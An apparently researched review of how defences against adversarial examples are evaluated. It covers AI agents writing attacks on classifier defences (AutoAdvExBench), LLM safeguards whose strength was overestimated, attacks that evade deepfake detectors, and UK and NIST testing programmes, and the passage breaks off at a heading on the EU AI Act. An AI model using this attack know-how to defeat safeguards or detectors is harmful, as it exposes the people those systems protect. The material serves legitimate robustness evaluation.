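Custom attacks would take people much less work if AI agents could design them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they can. An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it may alter each one. It succeeds if its altered pictures cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level.

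The benchmark has 75 defences. Of these, 24 are published defences that were rewritten for a Google self-study course to make them easy to analyse. The other 51 use researchers' own code. To find them, Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of preprints, more than 600,000 papers, and selected 211 that described sufficiently different defences and came with code. They could run the code from only 46 papers, mostly because the rest depended on outdated software or lacked instructions.

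The highest published scores come from the conference version of the paper, which Carlini and colleagues presented in July 2025.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. A benchmark made only of such exercises would not have shown that difference.

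Much of the difficulty was in working with the defences' code rather than designing attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 real defences. In 20 of those, it couldn't get the defence into a form that accepted a picture and returned an answer, and in nine more it couldn't obtain a gradient. None of the models in the first version of the study broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. Coding agents have improved a lot since these tests, so current ones would probably break more.

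A perfect score may be impossible, because some defences work. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench keeps well over half of its accuracy under the best known attack, so even that attack would count as a failure here. A successful attack also does not always refute the original paper, since Carlini and colleagues sometimes used simplified versions of the defences. Attacks on some of the defences had already been published and could have been in the attacking models' training data, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help it much.

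The attempts cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence, depending on the model, so a developer could run an agent on every new defence before publishing it. That would weaken the argument that adaptive evaluation takes too long, although a failed attempt would still be only weak evidence that the defence is robust.

### Why language models are harder to evaluate

Image classifiers are unusually well suited to these tests. An attack succeeds if the label is wrong, the limit defines which changes to the image are allowed, and a gradient guides the search for a change that works. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models have none of these advantages.

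A typical attack on a language model tries to get it to produce harmful text, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use a second language model to judge the answers, and that judge can make mistakes or be open to attack itself. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while letting through every harmful answer the judge misses. Any text may be an attack, so there is no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit. Text also consists of separate words or characters, which makes it harder to improve an attack in small steps. Companies may change their models without notice, so a second team can't always repeat the first team's test.

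Rando and colleagues report that the original evaluations of several safeguards for language models overestimated how well they worked.

Rando and colleagues also consider the reply that the field has moved on from toy problems to real ones. A limit on pixel changes was always a stand-in for actual security, and researchers could define similar toy problems for text, such as attacks of a fixed length. They accept that demonstrating a real weakness can be worthwhile even if nobody can measure it exactly. But they want research that aims at scientific understanding to use narrow, well-defined problems, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a new defence is better than an old one. The image benchmarks support their case, since researchers needed a precise limit and a precise measure of success to show that so many defences had failed.

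### Nine thousand papers

Carlini told a workshop for AI safety researchers that in his field "we wrote over 9,000 papers in 10 years and got nowhere". In *Powering Up Capability Evaluations*, Casper (2024) repeats the remark and interprets it as advice to avoid any problem that includes the whole problem of adversarial examples.

That verdict is hard to dispute for most of the defences. Zhang and colleagues recognise only three approaches that have lasted: adversarial training, certified defences and randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of a picture to obtain a probabilistic guarantee. Researchers had proposed the basic idea of adversarial training, the most successful method, by 2014, so most of the 9,000 papers came after it.

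Adversarial training itself has made real progress, so "nowhere" is too harsh. Its score on CIFAR-10 has risen from the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured to almost 74%, even if much of that gain came from more data and computing. Determined attacks have lowered such scores only slightly. Carlini wrote in his earlier essay that he believed in this direction of research, and that he was concerned about how often leading conferences accepted broken defences.

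Part of the disagreement is about what a score of 70% is worth. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini says that such a score is much better than zero, but that an attacker can try four times and will probably succeed once. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance, the probability of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76.$$

This assumes the attacker can use four different pictures, since repeating the same attacks on a picture that survived them achieves little. A defence with 70% robust accuracy would barely hinder a spammer who needs only one of many images to get past a filter. But someone who has to alter one particular picture would fail about 70% of the time, unless they found a better attack.

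## Do the attacks in these tests resemble real ones?

Most benchmarks for adversarial examples use the same rules. The attacker is given a picture from the test set, may change it by no more than a set amount, $\varepsilon$, and knows everything about the classifier. These rules make scores comparable, but few real attackers are bound by them. A spammer writes the whole message, a vandal altering a road sign doesn't need to be subtle, and a fraudster rarely gets to inspect a bank's software.

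### The premises of the standard test

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences, most of which claimed to improve security. They then sorted attackers by what they are allowed to submit and looked for a real product or service that fitted each type.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
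|---|---|
| A given item with undetectable changes | None found |
| A given item with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks normal to a person | Wearing a disguise past a camera and a guard |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

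The attacker starts from a given item only in the first two rows. In the others, the attacker can choose a picture that the classifier already gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier mislabels one. Adversarial training makes this attack easier because robust models mislabel more unaltered pictures. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench mislabels 6.3% of them, so the attacker would need about 16 attempts on average, compared with about 200 against the best undefended model, which mislabels 0.5%.

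Ian Goodfellow disagreed with the paper's four other authors about this and explained why in a separate passage. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find one and repeat it. A gradient attack works on almost any picture against an undefended classifier, whereas the test set attack gives no control over which picture is misclassified. His objection is strongest when the attacker cares about one particular picture.

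The limit on the size of the change is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, but it changes many pixel values enough to exceed the limit. Many attackers also don't care whether anyone notices. Papers often justify their defences by describing an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash, but that attacker could knock the sign over instead.

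Gilmer and colleagues tested how far robustness extends beyond the limit. They used an adversarially trained classifier for handwritten digits that nobody had broken under the standard rules. When they changed only the background of each picture, leaving the digit legible, accuracy fell to 0%. An attacker who knew nothing about the classifier could also cause an error after a median of six attempts, each with one random straight line drawn across the picture.

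The standard rules also require the defender to move first, by publishing a classifier that can't then be changed, and give the attacker as long as necessary to defeat it. A spam filter's developers, however, can respond to each new trick, so a defence that fails against a fully informed attacker may still be useful for a while. The detectors of adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017 might have had some value as temporary defences of this kind, but few of their developers had said whether they were meant to be used that way.

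### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for attackers who work the way the benchmarks assume and found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning model detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the model was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The team examined a small part of the rest and found simple tricks that attackers have known for decades.

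This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages on which the model had low confidence, so it would have missed any page that the model misclassified with high confidence. It is also hard to infer an attacker's method from the finished page. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reused 100 of the pages, points out that only the attackers could confirm what they were trying to do. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this, and answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

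Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases of supposedly real attacks and found that some were demonstrations by academics with no malicious purpose, while others wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wants. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that, in systems that detect intruders on computer networks, outsiders can't see the model's gradients and have no intended way to query it.

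An attacker also faces more than one model. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, and the first ones block large-scale attempts, including the repeated trials that a black-box attack needs. The verdict is delayed and combines several layers, so a spammer may never learn which change affected it.

Researchers usually measure the effort a black-box attack takes by counting queries. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past hidden detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team needed 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing. A criminal might well prefer the quicker method, but of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences, none counted people's time and three gave a cost in money.

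A forger's easiest option may be to switch to a newer generator. That alone lowers many detectors' scores and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

### Small changes as a minimum requirement

The usual reply to these criticisms is that tiny changes are the least an attacker can make. Anyone who may repaint a picture may also alter it by 8/255. If $S$ is the set of small changes and $T$ is a larger set that includes them, then for every picture

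$$\min_{d \in T}\,[f(x+d) = y] \;\leq\; \min_{d \in S}\,[f(x+d) = y],$$

where the bracket is 1 for a correct answer. Robust accuracy against the wider attacks can therefore never be higher than against the small ones. A classifier that fails the standard test would also fail a more realistic test that allows small changes among others.

The inequality gives no information about a classifier that passes, as the experiment with handwritten digits shows. Goodfellow and two colleagues originally proposed small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping that its solutions would carry over to harder problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defences optimised the measure directly and did not carry over to those problems.

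Not every secure system needs to pass a worst-case test. Companies deploy malware detectors assuming that a motivated attacker can get past them. The detectors would fail any worst-case test, but they still improve security because rewriting malware takes time and many attackers won't bother. Making a system pass also lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The reply supports continuing the research. No classifier yet keeps three-quarters of its CIFAR-10 answers under pixel changes of up to 8/255, so it seems unlikely that anyone could defend one against attackers with far more freedom. But the reply doesn't show that a higher score makes a product safer, which many of the papers claimed.

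### A contest without a limit on changes

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that removes the limit $\varepsilon$. The classifier has to tell birds from bicycles, but may abstain. An attacker can submit any picture and wins if, for example, every human judge sees an obvious bird and the classifier answers "bicycle". Human judges can replace $\varepsilon$ here only because almost nothing looks like both a bird and a bicycle.

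Each classifier must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, because one that always abstained would never make a mistake. It may abstain on any attack. It must also resist every attack picture that anyone has submitted before, and its developers must publish the code and the trained model.

The organisers planned to select promising defences every few weeks and pay a small prize to the first team that broke each one. Half of the prize money would go to attackers and half to the first defence that survived 90 days after its selection. A single confident error would end a defence's run, so the contest would measure worst-case rather than average performance.

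If no attack succeeds in ninety days, the defence may be sound, or few skilled people may have tried to break it. Prizes for attackers were meant to make the second explanation less likely. The all-or-nothing rule also can't show gradual progress, because a classifier with one weakness would lose just like one with thousands. In speech recognition, gradual progress kept funders interested for decades.

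Brown and colleagues began their contest with a warm-up that tested classifiers against three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels and one that moved or rotated the picture. They expected many entries to withstand these without being robust to anything else, and planned to start the main contest once researchers had clearly solved the warm-up. When they published the design, they had not set the size of the prize, and no defence had yet faced the unrestricted attackers. The contest has had little influence on the defences that researchers trust. The three approaches that Zhang and colleagues recognised in 2024 as lasting were all developed mainly for changes of limited size.

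### GARD's simulated streets

DARPA tried to make the tests more realistic in another way. Its *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) invited researchers to a four-year programme and criticised existing evaluations for using simplistic measures with little relevance to security. GARD would test defences in scenarios, each with its own threat model. Some would include changes to physical objects, several sensors at once, or limits on the attacker's time and computing power.

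The programme's main score was the share of lost accuracy that a defence recovers. If $N$ is the accuracy without an attack, $P$ the accuracy under attack with no defence, and $M$ the accuracy under attack with the new defence, the score is

$$\frac{M - P}{N - P}.$$

The targets for image defences were 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. The final target was extremely ambitious. Even on CIFAR-10, a much simpler task than GARD's, the current RobustBench leader would score only $73.71 / 94.78 \approx 0.78$, if we take $N$ and $P$ from a normally trained network.

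A second target compared how much of the lost accuracy the new defence recovered with how much an existing defence recovered. For sound and video, the new defence had to recover more than 100 times as much by the end. A defence can recover at most all of the lost accuracy, so this was possible only where the existing defence recovered less than 1% of it. DARPA warned that one of its additional measures, the difference $N - M$, could be gamed by choosing a weak attack.

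The test software, Armory, contains many of the scenarios. Armory's *Scenarios* lists speech recognition, speaker identification and satellite pictures that combine radar with ordinary light, where the attacker may alter only one of the two. Several scenarios use a driving simulator with a green rectangle in the scene. The attacker fills the rectangle with any pattern, called a patch, and the software adjusts the patch's lighting so that it looks printed and placed there.

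Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* measures how such a patch affects an undefended system that detects people and vehicles. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the system misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

| View | Sensors | No attack | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street level | Camera | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Street level | Camera and depth | 0.90 | 0.50 |
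| From above | Camera | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| From above | Camera and depth | 0.58 | 0.19 |

In the third row, the system went from detecting about four nonexistent objects per picture to detecting 54. A depth sensor helped, but the system still lost 44% of its score at street level and 67% from above. The two views aren't directly comparable, because the attacker could change the measured depth by up to three metres at street level but only three centimetres from above. Each result is based on only 15 or 20 pictures.

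These figures describe the baseline systems, not the defences DARPA paid for, but they do show that simple defences achieve little. Compressing the pictures, Armory's standard defence, raised the score in the second row from 0.50 to 0.57, a recovery of 0.18 on DARPA's scale. In Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*, a system follows one pedestrian through a video. Compression raised the overlap between its estimate and the pedestrian's true position from 0.15 to 0.17 under attack, but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.45 without an attack. When the system had to follow several pedestrians, compression made the results worse even under attack, according to Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*.

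The scenarios are still only partly physical. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) explains that GARD's seventh evaluation added patches to finished pictures instead of placing them in the simulated scene, where weather and nearby objects change how they look. GARD also used *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches placed in real scenes. These are more realistic, but the patches were designed to attack three particular detection models, so they can't adapt to a new defence.

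DARPA (2021) reported that developers commonly expect a defence to work against a range of attacks, then find that it fails against slight variations. The GARD programme wound down in fiscal 2024. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said that the programme had built state-of-the-art defences and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. He gave no scores to compare with the 2019 targets. GARD's clearest legacy is its public software, which anyone can now use to test a model through a successor, Armory-library.

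### Pictures that are hard without an attacker

A self-driving car also has to cope with stop signs blown over by the wind and pedestrians in shirts printed with road signs. Gilmer and colleagues recommend work on such natural failures, partly because an attacker can exploit them too. Twitter users fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that recognises hot dogs, with ordinary objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone, presumably without knowing anything about its model.

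ImageNet-A, a set of hard but unaltered photographs, tests this kind of failure. Scores on it rise with ordinary accuracy, but robustness to deliberate changes does not. General progress in image recognition therefore reduces natural failures but can't be relied on to stop an attacker. A benchmark for a real product would need to test for both natural failures and deliberate attacks.

### Attacks on fake-media detectors

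A fake video detector is a classifier with two classes, so a forger can attack it in the same way. The standard rules fit this case better than most of the others. The forger starts from a finished fake, must keep what it shows, and wants viewers to notice nothing odd. Small changes suit the forger well, though they needn't be invisible, since people are used to poor video.

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) examined a detector that was trained on images from one generator and could recognise the output of ten others. Its AUC was 0.97, and stayed above 0.94 after the images were compressed and blurred. With full access to the detector, they could reduce its AUC to 0.0005 by changing pixel values by at most one step out of 255. With no access, they prepared the images using their own detector, which had about three times the target's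 error rate, and the target's AUC still fell to 0.22.

The detector was also much more fragile than an ordinary classifier. Fooling an ImageNet classifier of the same design half the time took a change more than 16 times as large. This may be because generators leave faint traces, which a faint change can hide or imitate. Making real pictures look fake was harder than making fakes look real. To get half of the pictures misclassified, Carlini and Farid had to alter just under 7% of the pixels in real ones and 1% in fakes.

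The winners of Facebook's contest had the same weakness. In *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (2020), Neekhara, Dolhansky and two colleagues attacked the top three entries. Three of the four researchers worked at Facebook AI. With full access to the detectors, they fooled every one they studied. They then assumed a more realistic forger, who has one published detector and wants to get past another. At first, videos altered to fool one detector often failed against another, because each detector finds, crops and resizes faces in its own way. They then designed changes that survive these differences, and concluded that forgers could easily bypass the winning entries.

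They also produced a single pattern that works on most videos. If one expert shared such a pattern, people with no technical skill could use it, which weakens the argument that real attackers won't go to the trouble. An attacker could also make a genuine video look fake to discredit it.

These results bear on whether developers should publish their detectors. Earlier black-box attacks on video detectors needed many queries and a score for every frame, both of which a platform can refuse to provide. An attack that transfers from a published detector works without them. Facebook's rule that prize winners release their detectors as open source therefore gave forgers useful models for developing attacks, although Carlini and Farid succeeded using a detector they had trained themselves.

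Later benchmarks made such attacks a standard test. *RAID* (2025) contains 216,000 altered images, made from the output of four image generators. Its developers had full access to seven detectors and altered the images to fool all of them at once. The method requires no access to the detector being tested, yet the images lowered the performance of every new detector the developers tried.

A ready-made collection of attack images takes little effort to use, and *RAID* rightly presents its own as a screening test, in which failure is a strong sign that a detector isn't robust. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the images are fixed in advance and a developer can train a detector to recognise them without making it resistant to new attacks.

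The AADD-2025 challenge, part of the ACM Multimedia conference, asked entrants to attack detectors while keeping the pictures' visual quality high. According to *ARMOR++* (2026), its pictures are generated faces in a low-quality and a high-quality set. *ARMOR++* uses the challenge to test attacks prepared on substitute detectors and then tried on others. The quality rule is closer to a forger's real needs than a limit on how much each pixel may change. But *ARMOR++* evaluates only fakes, and a detector that calls everything fake would look perfectly robust on such a test. A benchmark for defenders would also need real pictures.

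Most of this work concerns still pictures or single frames. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Fake-Video Detectors Under Adversarial Perturbations* (Musso, 2026) compares several designs of video detector under four standard attacks that cause similar visible distortion. The attacks use the detector's gradients, so they assume the attacker has full access to it. Musso also tests how well the attacks transfer between designs.

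Detectors that judge each frame separately failed under every attack. Networks that process several frames together did a little better. Vision transformers, which compare all parts of the video with one another, resisted all but the most aggressive attacks. Adding a second branch that analyses motion didn't help, because the detector calculates the motion from the same altered frames.

The poor result for single frames is consistent with the attacks on Facebook's winners, all of which worked frame by frame. The good result for transformers deserves more caution because all four attacks are general, and defences against adversarial examples have often withstood general attacks and then failed against one designed for them. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Fake-Video Detectors Under Adversarial Perturbations* supports a ranking of designs under these attacks, but can't show that any design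 is safe.

### Contests in rounds

A fixed set of attacks doesn't account for how forgers adapt to detectors. The DeepFake Game Competition, held with still pictures in 2021 and video in 2022, addressed this by having some teams make face swaps and others build detectors, with each side's score depending on the other's entries. The fakes also had to be convincing, since an unrecognisable face would easily get past a detector but be useless.

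This resembles the 2017 NIPS contest, but the attackers there altered pictures that the organisers supplied, while these forgers could change the whole process of making a fake. They could improve the face swap, add small changes to fool detectors, or both. This models a real forger better than a collection of old deepfakes or an 8/255 limit on pixel changes does.

The drawback is that scores from different years aren't comparable unless the organisers rerun old detectors on the new fakes. The results also depend on who enters, because a detector looks strong when the forgers are weak. BitMind's system runs continuously and tries to solve that problem by paying both the forgers and the people who build detectors.

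### Deliberate attacks and ordinary compression

Compression removes traces of forgery, so it moves a detector's AUC towards 0.5, as happened in the SAFE contest. A deliberate attack can push the AUC far below 0.5, because it gives the fakes the features that the detector associates with real pictures.

A detector can withstand compression and blurring but still fail under attack. The detector Carlini and Farid attacked lost at most 0.03 of its AUC to compression and blurring, but nearly all of it to an attack. Developers who tested only compression would have called it robust. Compression also doesn't reliably undo an attack. *Nearly Solved?* (2024) cites attacks on video detectors that still work after common forms of video compression.

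Compression probably causes more failures today than attacks do, because it affects almost every video online. In the SAFE contest, the winning detector caught 84% of untouched fakes and 66% after compression and other processing, a loss of 18 percentage points. If a share $q$ of forgers instead attacked the detector and always succeeded, the loss would be $0.84q$, which reaches 0.18 only when $q$ is about 21%. The case studies of Apruzzese and colleagues contain no evidence that attacks on detectors are that common.

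But the fakes in that share may do more harm than the others. A forger who wants to swing an election or steal millions has more reason to test a video against detectors than someone making a joke. Developers should still fix a detector's problems with compression first, but a newsroom judging one important video can't assume that its maker didn't try to fool the detector.

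## Can official tests tie scores to real threats?

Governments have started to test deepfake detectors themselves, because police forces, courts and public buyers need to know how a product handles the fakes they receive. They can rarely learn this from academic benchmarks, which researchers mostly build from material they can collect and share freely. Officials have access to seized phones and fraud reports, but often have to keep that material secret.

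### The UK's evaluation framework

On 5 February 2026 the British government announced a framework for testing all types of detection tools. According to the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, the framework will test leading detectors against sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation and show police where detection still fails. The government will then use it to set expectations for industry. The Home Office runs the project with several other departments, the tax authority and the Alan Turing Institute, according to the government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*.

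According to the announcement, an estimated eight million deepfakes were shared in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. An earlier UK government case study, *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, gives the same eight million as a projection. Neither source divides the total by type of harm, so the figure does not help in deciding how much weight each threat should have in a test.

The framework grew out of a 2024 contest that gave teams eight weeks to work with about two million real and synthetic items. The teams made 17 submissions, and four of the resulting tools went on to benchmark testing and user trials. The organisers concluded that data closer to real police work would have helped. For their next project, a detection tool called EVITA, they focused less on the volume of data and built a reusable "gold standard" test set, which also covers detectors of child sexual abuse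 material. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Jess Phillips (2025) said that by September 2025 the government was considering its evaluation tool as a possible global standard.

The framework measures accuracy, false alarms, missed fakes, resistance to adversarial attacks, and how usable a tool is for investigators with a lot of material. Phillips (2026), in *Disinformation*, adds that the results should help public bodies decide what to buy. Few academic benchmarks for fake video measure even the first four.

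The framework counts the two kinds of error separately, which matters because users have different priorities. Police told the project's staff that a single seized phone can hold up to a million images of child abuse. One likely use of a detector is to separate generated images from photographs of children who need to be found. If 900,000 of the images were genuine and the detector labelled 1% of those as generated, 9,000 photographs of real victims could drop out of the search. A bank has the opposite priority, because a missed fake costs it more than a second check on an honest customer. The best detector for the police may therefore be a poor choice for a bank, even if both use the same scoring rule in their tests.

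### The live event and the unpublished results

In January 2026 the Home Office held a four-day event at Microsoft's London offices, where teams had to sort real, fake and partly manipulated media under time pressure. The five scenarios covered victim identification, election security, organised crime, impersonation and fraudulent documents. Each had its own data, which the organisers released at different times. The government counted more than 350 participants, including Interpol and members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on* reports that the organisers counted over 450, in sixteen teams.

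The event tested people and tools together, which is closer to police work than running a detector on a folder of files. But a team's result depends on its analysts as well as its software, so the results would be hard to use for choosing a product.

No scores from either the event or the framework appear to be public. A member of Parliament asked for an evaluation of the framework. Phillips replied on 17 February, in a second answer titled *Disinformation*, that the government would not publish the framework because adversaries could use it to get past defences. The reply covered only the framework itself, so it doesn't strictly rule out publishing results.

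There are strong reasons to keep the test files secret, along with any list of which generators fool which detectors, since a forger could use that list to pick a generator. The reasons for hiding overall error rates are weaker. The SAFE contest kept its videos hidden but published every leading team's scores. Complete secrecy would also make it hard to set expectations for industry, because companies can't design products to meet a standard they aren't allowed to read.

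Buyers outside government have little other evidence to rely on. DSIT's *Deepfake detection technology* (2026), a market study for the UK's technology department, describes both the technology and its market as still in their early stages.

### What happens after a detection

Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, called the UK's deepfake detection framework a solid start but said that once a detector has found a fake, "the biggest question is what to do next". He argues in The Register's *UK's 'world-first' deepfake detection framework unlikely to stop the fakes, says expert* that reputable websites will probably remove a suspected fake quickly without scientific proof, while anonymous ones may not cooperate even with proof. He wants laws changed worldwide instead of voluntary codes.

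The government partly agrees. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said in the February announcement that detection was "only part of the solution". She also pointed to new offences for creating intimate images without consent and a planned ban on the tools that make them, neither of which depends on a detector's score.

Kolochenko's objection also matters for how officials design tests, because what happens after detection determines which mistakes are tolerable. Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that the UK's Electoral Commission, which regulates elections, is developing a system to tell candidates about significant deepfakes within three hours of posting. Its chief executive gave the example of a fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election, in which Catherine Connolly, the eventual winner, appeared to announce that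 she was withdrawing and that the vote was off.

A candidate who is warned about a possible fake video knows at once whether they said the words in it, so an occasional false alarm does little harm. But a warning that arrives after the polls close is useless. A suitable test for this warning system would measure the share of important fakes it reports within three hours, which neither AUC nor balanced accuracy measures.

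### The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS benchmark

Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS, a human rights organisation specialising in video, released the MNW benchmark in July 2025. Anyone can download it for non-commercial use. In *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) argue that older contests offered many examples from few generators, and that a test needs a few examples from as many generators as possible.

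| Medium | Generators | Items from each |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 43 | 250 |
| Fully generated video | 13 | 10 |
| Impersonation video | 14 | 10 |
| Speech | 40 | 1,000 |

For pictures and video, the team concentrated on recent generators, because samples from older ones are easy to find online. It kept the samples small, which made it practical to include services that work only through a website. The team also wanted to discourage people from training detectors on the samples, and small samples leave too little material to train a good one. For the speech clips, the team used voices released with the generators where it could, and otherwise chose from the voices of 206 dead people, whom the rules on research with human subjects don't protect. It removed the sound from all the videos.

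Small samples make the results for each video generator very imprecise. If a detector catches eight of ten videos from one generator, its true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. For a generator with 250 images, an 80% result is accurate to within about five points. Roca and colleagues point out that ten videos contain about 1,200 frames, but frames from the same clip are too similar to add much independent evidence.

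The total of more than 50,000 items also overstates the variety. Speech accounts for 40,000 of them, and 30,000 of those are copies of the other 10,000 with added noise, background sounds or a different speed. Roca and colleagues describe these changes as adversarial, though nobody designed them to fool a particular detector. The collection also has 250 images that better test resistance to a determined forger, because the team altered them with full knowledge of a detector and used attacks that had also fooled other detectors.

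All the items the team generated are fake, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. The benchmark's only source of real media is a set of cases from WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious media from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups to forensic experts. The experts label each case as likely manipulated, likely authentic or inconclusive. "Likely authentic" means only that they found no evidence of AI manipulation, which is weaker evidence of authenticity than tracing a clip to its source.

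Those cases are the benchmark's closest link to real threats. Nobody can mark a detector's answers to the inconclusive ones right or wrong, but they can still show whether it reports near certainty about a file that experts couldn't judge. WITNESS has also developed a broader standard for detection tools. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, bases this standard on problems that journalists and activists meet in practice, including detectors that don't explain their verdicts or that fail in unfamiliar contexts.

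Roca and colleagues forbid training on the data but admit they can't enforce this, so they advise buyers not to use the benchmark to evaluate commercial detectors. The advice is honest, but buyers are the people who most need an independent test, and the benchmark has no hidden data that could serve them.

Regular updates reduce the problem, since a company can't train on files that don't exist yet. The team plans to add material every spring and autumn, according to IEEE Spectrum's *MNW deepfake detector tracks evolving AI artifacts*. Microsoft lists spring 2026 as the latest update and warns that some of the generators' release dates and origins may be wrong. A wrong date could mislead anyone testing whether a detector can handle generators released after it.

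### Tests for forensic examiners in the US

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing a programme called Guardians of Forensic Evidence. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST consider turning it into a formal guideline and a voluntary forensic benchmark (NIST, *Artificial Intelligence Update*, 2026).

The programme started out as a fairly conventional contest. Guan, Zhang and Horan (2024), in *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, planned an open evaluation in which detectors would give each image a confidence score and be ranked on a leaderboard. The detectors would be trained on fakes from older generators and tested on fakes from both older and newer generators. In a pilot study with two detectors, one had trouble with the newer generators and the other did well. Guan and colleagues also applied filters such as blur, noise and compression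 to the images.

By August 2026 NIST had shifted its emphasis from ranking detectors to teaching forensic examiners how to test them. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes a Deepfake Challenge Kit with sample data, scoring software and a technical guide to writing reports that can stand up in court. Examiners are supposed to practice with the kit, then build their own test sets from material like their casework, including poor surveillance footage and files that social networks have compressed. They are also supposed to repeat the tests periodically and after every software update. NIST also planned a public request for information about the tools and evidence that examiners work with.

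A laboratory that builds its own test set ties the score closely to the threat, because it knows what kind of evidence it receives. But laboratories with different test sets can't compare their results, and a small laboratory may struggle to collect enough verified fakes for a precise score.

NIST recommends both the ROC curve and the area under it (AUC). The curve is more useful in court because it gives the error rates at the threshold the examiner used, while AUC averages over all thresholds. An examiner has to defend a verdict on one file at one threshold, and the US Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision lists a method's known or potential error rate among the factors a judge may consider.

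### GenAI: Deepfakes 2026

NIST is also preparing another forensic evaluation, GenAI: Deepfakes 2026. According to NIST's *GenAI*, it starts with generated faces that belong to no real person. NIST uses these to make face swaps, body swaps and changes of context, then checks the results with face verification software, which judges whether two pictures show the same person. NIST also applies adversarial attacks to selected images while keeping them realistic to human viewers. The evaluation combines fake detection and resistance to adversarial examples, which most benchmarks treat separately.

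Using invented people avoids the consent problem of the early video datasets. But NIST doesn't explain where the test's real photographs will come from. If they showed actual people and every fake showed an invented face, a detector might learn to recognise the invented faces instead of the manipulation.

NIST justifies the project by saying that detectors lose 45–50% of their performance when they move from academic tests to operational use. This range matches the relative drops in AUC that Chandra and colleagues reported for Deepfake-Eval-2024. If NIST's figure comes from there, it measures how much worse free detectors did on a harder benchmark and does not cover the products that police or companies have installed.

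NIST's description of Deepfakes 2026 includes no scoring rule or dates. NIST scheduled its GenAI challenges on text and image watermarks for October 2026, and lists others on images and audio as upcoming. Its description of Guardians doesn't mention Deepfakes 2026, or vice versa. The new dataset could become the voluntary benchmark that the Action Plan recommended, but that is a guess.

Neither project deals with live identity checks, in which a fraudster can feed a fake into the software in place of the camera's picture. NIST's *PREP0003810 Job Description* (2026), for a research post, notes that some products are marketed as detecting such attacks but that no well-established metrics, tests or standards exist for them. The researcher would lay the groundwork for a permanent evaluation like the one NIST runs for face recognition. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes,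 AI-generated IDs*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security is also extending its tests of remote identity checks to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

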